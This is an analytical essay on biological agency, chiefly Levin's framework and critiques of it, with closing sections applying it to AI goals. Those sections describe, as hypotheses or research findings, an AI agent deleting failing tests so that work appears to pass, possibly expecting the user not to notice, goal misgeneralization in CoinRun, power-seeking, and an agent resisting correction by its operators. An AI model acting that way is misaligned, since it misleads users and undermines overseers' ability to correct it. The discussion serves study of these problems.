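In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda holds that an account of agency is scientifically legitimate only if it gives agency a place among the causes of things and agency is indispensable to explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that biologists can do without the concept. They mainly criticize the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Levin and Resnik don't make that claim, but several of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments still apply to them.

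DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone doesn't identify a goal. Animals tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody calls death their goal. They conclude that a goal explains something only if biologists can link it to a detectable feature of the system other than the outcome. Studying the signals and feedback involved in wound healing can help predict when it will fail, but saying that the tissue has the goal of healing doesn't. They also reject the argument that agency must have existed in some lesser degree before brains evolved. They point out that birds evolved gradually, but their wingless ancestors didn't fly to a lesser degree.

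The science writer Philip Ball thinks they mistake a phenomenon for a theory. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he compares agency to melting, which is real even though the behaviour of molecules explains it. He adds that natural selection may be why foxes chase hares, but you can't use it to predict how a particular chase will go. This is a good defence of the word "agency", but it doesn't remove the need for a detectable feature, and Ball concedes that how to identify goals is a fair question.

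Flatworms could provide that feature, because researchers can measure a worm's voltage pattern before they cut it. If correcting the voltages alone had a lasting effect, researchers would have found the target independently of the outcome. The two-headed worms also show why adaptation isn't a complete answer. Natural selection presumably produced the machinery of regeneration, but it is unlikely to have favoured a second head in place of a tail. To predict what a treated worm will grow, a biologist needs to know its present state as well as its ancestry.

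DiFrisco and Gawne could describe that state as one of several attractors without losing any predictions. Whether "setpoint" is a better word depends on whether the voltage pattern works like a thermostat's dial, which sets the temperature the system corrects toward, or like a bowl, whose shape makes a ball settle at the bottom.

Levin and Resnik argue that knowing the properties of genes and proteins was not enough to discover the effects they describe, and that hypotheses about goals led to the experiments. This is good evidence that thinking about goals is useful in research, but a useful assumption can still be false. For that reason, Bourrat and Barron recommend goals as a source of hypotheses but warn against taking them literally.

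Jaeger attacks the framework more harshly in his blog post "Why TAME is lame". The philosopher Matthew Segall reports two of Jaeger's complaints in his Footnotes2Plato essay *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024): that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution, and that Levin's experimental work already presupposes a particular metaphysics. Levin and Resnik reply to the first that their ideas don't depend on any one experimental approach or dataset. That is true, but the flatworm voltages are the best candidate so far for a target that an experimenter can rewrite, and the framework would be much less persuasive without them.

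### Measuring the advantage over chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to make claims about intelligence measurable. They compare the cost of reaching a goal by a random walk, τ_blind, with the organism's own cost, τ_agent:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and a score of 2 means it is 100 times more efficient than chance.

Their simpler case is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that has to travel 100 micrometres to food. They estimate that a random walk would take L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly a wandering cell spreads out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, that is 15,000–20,000 seconds. An amoeba following a chemical gradient takes about 100 seconds, so K is 2.2–2.3. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that using L²/(2D), another standard formula, would lower K to 1.9–2.0.

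That is a small change. Distance has a larger effect, because the random walk's time grows with the square of the distance, while the directed journey's time grows only in proportion to it. If the food were ten times further away and the amoeba moved at the same speed, K would rise by 1. Chis-Ciure and Levin say their measure corrects for task difficulty, but here the same amoeba scores higher just for making a longer trip.

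The flatworm case depends far more on the baseline. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most *Dugesia japonica* worms within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a solution requires the right ten genes to change together, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

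The ten is an assumption, not a measurement. Repeating the calculation with other numbers gives very different scores.

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider ten changes a conservative estimate, and they acknowledge that K is only as good as its baseline. But the baseline also assumes that nine correct changes don't help without the tenth. If each change helped a little, the cells could find them one at a time. With 2,700 options and 100,000 cells, each change would take one round of 30 hours, and all ten would take about twelve days. K would then be negative. A search that keeps its improvements isn't completely blind, but it doesn't need a plan of the finished head.

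K also fails to distinguish a controller from a ball in a bowl. A puzzle about proteins that the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal raised in the 1960s shows why. A protein chain with 100 links, each of which can take three positions, has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, but many real proteins fold within a second, because they move toward states of lower energy much as a ball rolls downhill. If folding takes one second, K is about 35, well above the flatworm's score. Levin might credit a protein with a little intelligence, but a biologist still couldn't use a high K to determine whether a tissue has a setpoint.

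### Patterns from outside physics

Jaeger's other complaint, about metaphysics, looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Segall replied that year that Levin used words like "mind" and "agency" as tools for prediction and said fairly little about metaphysics in his published articles. In September 2026, however, Levin argued for non-physicalist models of mind in *Ingressing Minds*. He wrote on X that none of his other unpopular positions had generated as much pushback, according to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), which calls the idea the Platonic space hypothesis.

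Levin begins with engineered organisms that were not themselves shaped by selection. One example is the anthrobot, a small cluster of human cells that swims and can begin to repair damaged neural tissue. He argues that its form and behaviour, like those of other physical things, express patterns from a structured, non-physical space. He places mathematical truths in that space, along with some kinds of minds further along the same spectrum. He proposes that mind relates to body as mathematical facts relate to physics.

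Levin explains the idea with a triangle. Suppose a triangle of a particular shape has to evolve. Once evolution has found two of the angles, it doesn't have to search for the third, because the angles must add up to 180°. In a comment on Footnotes2Plato, a reader named Nathan Sweet accepts that the constraint is real but asks what the non-physical space adds. Would it change any prediction about which forms appear, or how long they take to evolve?

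In February 2026, Levin and Resnik described their framework as compatible with scientific materialism and said it did not assume irreducible minds, dualism or vitalism. Strictly, Levin can accept this and still hold that non-physical patterns have effects, since a framework can leave open a question that he answers elsewhere. But he and Resnik also wrote that mind and agency are ultimately compatible with the objects and processes of physics and chemistry. That is hard to reconcile with such patterns, unless physics already allows for them.

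The control account of regeneration needs only a stored reference, a way of sensing the present shape, and cells that act on the difference. All of these can be physical, so the account doesn't need these Platonic patterns. It does rely on mathematics, such as the fact that repeatedly halving a gap brings it close to zero, but so does every account of a thermostat. The tadpole and flatworm experiments would have the same results whether or not a Platonic space exists, so they aren't evidence for one.

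Engineered organisms might be a better test, though their cells have an evolutionary history. Anthrobots, for example, come from human airway cells, whose beating hairs evolved to move mucus. To support the hypothesis, Levin would have to use it to predict what a new organism will do before anyone builds it, and his predictions would have to be better than those of biologists who know only its cells, its surroundings and the relevant mathematics.

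## Does the account clarify or blur what goals mean for AI systems?

Nobody yet knows whether a salamander's limb keeps a target shape, or where it would keep one. A researcher can, however, inspect every number in a neural cellular automaton, a grid of simulated cells that all run the same small trained network and receive information only from their neighbours. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), which Levin co-authored, describes grids trained to grow from a single cell into a picture, most famously a green gecko, and to regrow parts that a user erased.

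### Growing a gecko

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four set its colour and opacity, and the other twelve are hidden, so training doesn't require them to take any particular value. At each step, a cell receives its own numbers and two measures of how each number varies across the surrounding 3 × 3 block, one horizontal and one vertical. The network turns these 48 inputs into 16 changes, which the cell adds to its state:

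x(t + 1) = x(t) + f(neighbourhood at time t)

Every cell uses the same function f. In the usual version, each cell skips about half its updates at random. No cell receives its own coordinates or a view of the whole picture.

Training starts from one live cell and runs the grid for dozens of steps or more. The program then computes the loss, which *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics* (2026) describes as the average squared difference between the grid's colours and opacities and those of the target image. If a cell's green value is 0.7 where the image has 0.9, the squared difference is 0.04. The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss and repeats the process.

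Mordvintsev and colleagues compared three kinds of training. When they trained the network only to grow the image, some patterns later exploded or decayed, though a few happened to regrow missing parts. Networks trained to keep the image for longer often gained some ability to regrow missing parts. Networks also trained on damaged patterns regrew them much better, especially in the middle of the picture.

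The reason is that training improves only what the loss measures. A gecko growing from a single cell doesn't pass through a half-erased stage, so a network trained only to grow never encounters one in training. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes a program that cuts random circular holes in some of the patterns before running the network, then penalizes the network for any hole it leaves unfilled. The program also replaces the worst pattern with a fresh single cell, so the network continues to train on growth. Training can produce odd solutions. Mordvintsev recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) that some animals couldn't keep their eyes stable and grew a third.

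### Where is the gecko's target?

During training, the target is an image file used to compute the loss. After training, the automaton never compares the whole picture with a reference, so you could delete the file and the gecko would still regrow. This supports the sceptical reading of the tadpole experiments, which is that parts restore a face by adjusting to their neighbours, without a map of the face.

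The information must still be somewhere, and the obvious place is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A gecko 40 cells wide and 40 high has 6,400 colour and opacity values, and the network has about 8,000 weights. The network is large enough to store the whole picture, although a cell without coordinates couldn't simply look up its own colour.

Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Sebastian Risi, Ben Hartl and Levin in which an automaton with a memory could reproduce a picture either by storing it pixel by pixel or by adjusting its network. Training favoured the stored copy when there was no noise, but with noise it made use of the network, which could learn to resist disturbance and also learned a new target faster. So a developing system may do better with a rule that rebuilds the shape than with a picture of it.

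In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) started with a trained network W and added a fixed pattern of weight changes A, multiplied by a strength s, to give W + sA. One such pattern changed the width of the finished picture and another its height. The changes worked at sizes outside the training range and transferred to other pictures grown by networks with the same base. An experimenter could therefore adjust the endpoint, somewhat like turning a thermostat's dial, without redesigning each cell's behaviour.

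But this dial changes the rule that every cell runs, which is more like altering gene regulation than rewriting a flatworm's voltages. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review, describes other automata that leave the weights alone and give cells extra channels that carry a fixed signal, such as a label for the picture to grow. That signal is closer to the separate record that Levin thinks flatworms have. Since engineers can build both kinds, regrowth alone can't show which kind a flatworm is.

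The target can also be described as an attractor of the running system. Kvalsund and Stovold (*Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) trained three versions of the gecko without random skipping and followed their hidden numbers for thousands of steps. The gecko kept its shape, but none of the three versions became completely still. When the researchers cut large holes in the picture, it always returned, but in two versions the hidden numbers sometimes settled into a different pattern. In one of these versions, the new pattern was on average 0.6 units from the old one, compared with 0.0009 for a run that returned to the old pattern.

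So two geckos can look the same but differ internally, as the normal-looking worms differed from untreated ones. Damaging the geckos again would show whether the hidden difference affects what grows back.

The computer scientist Ken Stanley warns in Quanta Magazine that evolution, unlike this kind of training, never had an ideal fish to copy. The automaton shows several ways a body could hold a target shape, but not which of them, if any, evolution found.

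### Numbers that sort themselves

Someone chose the gecko. Levin is more interested in goals that nobody chose, and Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for them in a system with very little room to hide one. They took rows of 100 numbers in random order and gave each number its own rule for changing places:

- Bubble: swap with a neighbour if the two are out of order.
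- Insertion: move left past a larger neighbour once everything to the left is sorted.
- Selection: try to take the leftmost place, and if a smaller number holds it, try the next place along.

All three rules sorted the row and tolerated some damage. The researchers froze some numbers so that they couldn't start a swap, though others could still move them. Rows using the bubble rule averaged zero errors with one frozen number and 2.64 with three.

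The rows sometimes became less ordered before becoming more so, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. Their index for the bubble rule rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, and they conclude that the rows backtrack more when they meet obstacles. But the index divides the net gain by the size of the setback, so a higher score can mean less backtracking. A setback of 2 followed by a gain of 3 scores 0.5, while a setback of 1 followed by the same gain scores 2. The individual numbers also have no measure of the row's overall order, so they can't be trading order now for more order later.

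The more surprising result came from mixed rows, in which the researchers randomly assigned each number one of two rules. Partway through the sort, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, although neither rule refers to clustering or depends on which rule another number has. They measured the share of numbers whose neighbour had the same rule, and as a control they gave the numbers different labels but identical rules.

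| Mixture | Peak share, identical rules | Peak share, different rules | When the peak came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 19% |

The effect is real but modest, and it disappears by the end of the sort because the final order depends only on the numbers' values. Zhang and colleagues then used only the values 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, so that clusters could remain in a sorted row. Clustering persisted in the two mixtures that included selection sort, ending at about 0.65 and 0.7. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, it peaked 13% of the way through.

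Differences in speed probably explain the clustering. Pure selection rows needed about 1,100 swaps, while bubble and insertion rows each needed about 2,450 to 2,500. If joggers and walkers set off together, they soon form two groups, even though none of them is trying to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering, but also describe the behaviour as aiming for a particular level, such as 0.69.

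To meet Levin's own standard, a system must do more than happen to reach a certain level. An experimenter could test persistence by scattering the clusters halfway through, while keeping the row equally well sorted, to see whether they re-form. To test plasticity, some rows could start with a share of 0.2 and others with 0.9, to see whether both approach 0.69. Zhang and colleagues report neither test. A third experiment would give every number the same rule but make half of them act more slowly. If the clusters still appeared, they would be a side effect of speed. For now, clustering doesn't meet the standard, but sorting does, because the rows reach order from many starting points and despite some damage.

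### Motivations nobody designed

Levin cites the sorting study in his essay *Short thoughts on AI alignment* as evidence that even simple systems have goals and "intrinsic motivations" that their makers didn't put there. He thinks a system's real mind lies in what it does despite its design, and that we may learn little about it from a language model's words. The words could resemble those of a speaker with preferences while the system as a whole has a very different kind of mind that nobody has tried to identify.

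The essay makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that training can produce goals the designers didn't intend. Many AI safety researchers would accept this, and it doesn't depend on the clustering. The second is that such goals enter physical systems from the non-physical space Levin proposes. An unexpected goal isn't evidence for that, because training data, network structure and chance can all produce one.

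His warning about language is sensible. A model that has learned from human writing is likely to produce sentences about wanting things whether or not it wants them. A denial would be equally weak evidence, because developers can train a model to deny having wants.

Better evidence of a goal would come from interfering with the outcome a model supposedly pursues and checking whether it compensates. Suppose researchers suspect that a chatbot acts to keep conversations going. Long conversations alone would be weak evidence. The researchers could have users try to leave, limit the length of replies, or switch to a language in which the model has had little training. If the model compensated in a different way each time, perhaps by asking a question in one case and leaving a task unfinished in another, it would appear to be regulating the length of the conversation. The case would be considerably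 stronger if the researchers also found an internal state that tracks the expected length, and changing that state stopped the model from prolonging conversations.

The researchers would then have to ask where the goal came from. If human raters had rewarded engaging answers during training, that would explain the goal, even if no one intended it. The goal would support Levin's stronger claim only if it appeared in models whose training gave no direct or indirect advantage to longer conversations.

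Levin also objects to the idea of aligning AI with "human values", because societies disagree about what a good life is. He says anyone who aligns a system has to choose particular values and state them openly. That is a fair point about which goals to give an AI, but it doesn't help anyone find out which goals an existing system has.

### Does all error correction count?

In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026), Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, again including Levin, offer a general theory of what tissue and AI have in common. They propose that all cognition consists of building a map of a problem, revising it as new information arrives, and moving across it by repeatedly reducing error. In a regrowing flatworm, the map would be a space of possible bodies. In a language model, it is an embedding space, where each word becomes a list of numbers and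 words with related meanings lie close together.

Their AI examples include transformers, the networks behind most language models, which adjust those lists layer by layer to fit the surrounding text. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture appears. Both work by making small corrections, as a neural cellular automaton does.

But "error" refers to different things in these cases. During training, a program compares a language model's prediction with the actual next word. When the model later writes something new, there is no correct next word to compare with. Hartl and colleagues cite work showing that a transformer's attention mechanism is mathematically equivalent to a type of memory network that settles into low-energy states, which makes attention more like a ball settling in a bowl than a thermostat. An AI agent that runs a program,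 reads the error messages and tries again is a much better example of Levin's loop, because it compares a result with a standard and acts on the difference.

A theory that covers all of these must leave out much of what distinguishes them. Hartl and colleagues do suggest that groups of AI systems with partly separate maps may adapt better than one large system, which engineers could test. If the groups did adapt better, engineers would learn something about design, but the result wouldn't show that every step of error reduction pursues a goal.

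### How AI safety researchers define goals

AI safety researchers have also had to decide where one agent ends and another begins, which a setpoint alone doesn't determine. Andrew Critch, who mentions Levin in his essays on "boundaries", uses the boundary between a system and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane or a national border, to describe alignment problems.

Other researchers have reached similar ideas without building on Levin's work. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A ball in a bowl is one example. Flint separately calls a system retargetable if a very small change could make it move toward a different target. A heating system with a dial is retargetable in this sense, unlike the ball.

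*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heating system so that switching on the heater cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would keep switching the heater on as the room got colder, so it fails the test. A trained gecko automaton also fails, because its weights are fixed. The training process passes, because it would find different weights if the cells' updates had different effects. On this definition, the training process is a better candidate for an agent than the gecko that regrows its tail.

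*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures a narrower property, which is how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it is given. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from small subtasks, then tested it on a larger task that needed them all. Most models didn't use their abilities fully, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. The method distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that doesn't fully use it. But the experimenter supplies the goal, so the method can't find the hidden motivations that interest Levin.

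### The coin or the end of the level?

Levin's emphasis on disturbing a system is most useful when two goals normally lead to the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

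This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system placed in new conditions competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. During training, nobody could have told "get the coin" from "go to the end" by watching the AI succeed. Moving the coin revealed the difference, much as a second cut did for worms that looked alike. The researchers didn't need to ask what the AI understood or whether it was conscious.

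But one disturbance doesn't show whether the AI was heading for the end of the level or had just learned to keep moving right, which would resemble the fixed rule that moves an organ 10 to the left wherever it starts. Testing the AI on a level that ended on the left would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it turned round and found the end, that would suggest it was heading there, whereas running into the right-hand wall would suggest it had just learned to move right.

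### One word for four things

Using "goal" for everything that such tests might uncover causes confusion. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests. That request is an instruction. The training objective is the score that developers used to adjust the model's weights, perhaps months earlier. While working, the agent may compare the number of failing tests with a setpoint of zero. It may also plan by choosing steps based on their predicted consequences.

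Now suppose the agent deletes the failing tests. The user might have given a careless instruction, or training might have rewarded passing tests by any means. The agent might be reducing the number of failing tests to zero without representing why the tests matter, or it might have predicted that the user wouldn't notice. Each fault needs a different remedy, and only the last involves deception. The description "the agent pursued its goal" is true in all four cases, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

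Levin can make some of these distinctions. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) treats memory, anticipation, spatial range and variety of means as separate dimensions of the cognitive light cone. A honey bee, for instance, can navigate over long distances but may not look far ahead in time. Applying the same distinctions to AI would mean testing a system for foresight separately, even if it corrects errors well.

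Anatomical homeostasis by itself gives no reason to expect deception. To deceive someone, a system has to act to give them a false belief because of the effects that belief will have. A limb stump can regrow to the right length without representing the surgeon who amputated the limb, let alone what the surgeon believes.

The usual argument about power-seeking is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim, so a capable planner will tend to acquire them. This argument assumes either that the system can foresee their usefulness or that training or selection rewards getting them. A tumour can take over resources without foresight by continuing to grow, whereas a regenerating limb stops growing when it is complete.

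Resistance to correction also requires more than a control loop. A thermostat counteracts changes in the room's temperature, but it doesn't resist someone turning the dial. To do that, it would have to detect the attempt and treat the change of setpoint itself as an error. An AI agent with a model of its operators might do this. The concern would then be that model and how the agent uses it, both of which researchers can investigate directly.

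Having a setpoint doesn't give a system moral status either. Philosophers usually base moral status on the capacity to suffer or on having interests of one's own. Levin and Resnik's definition of an agent requires neither, and it includes thermostats, which can't be wronged.
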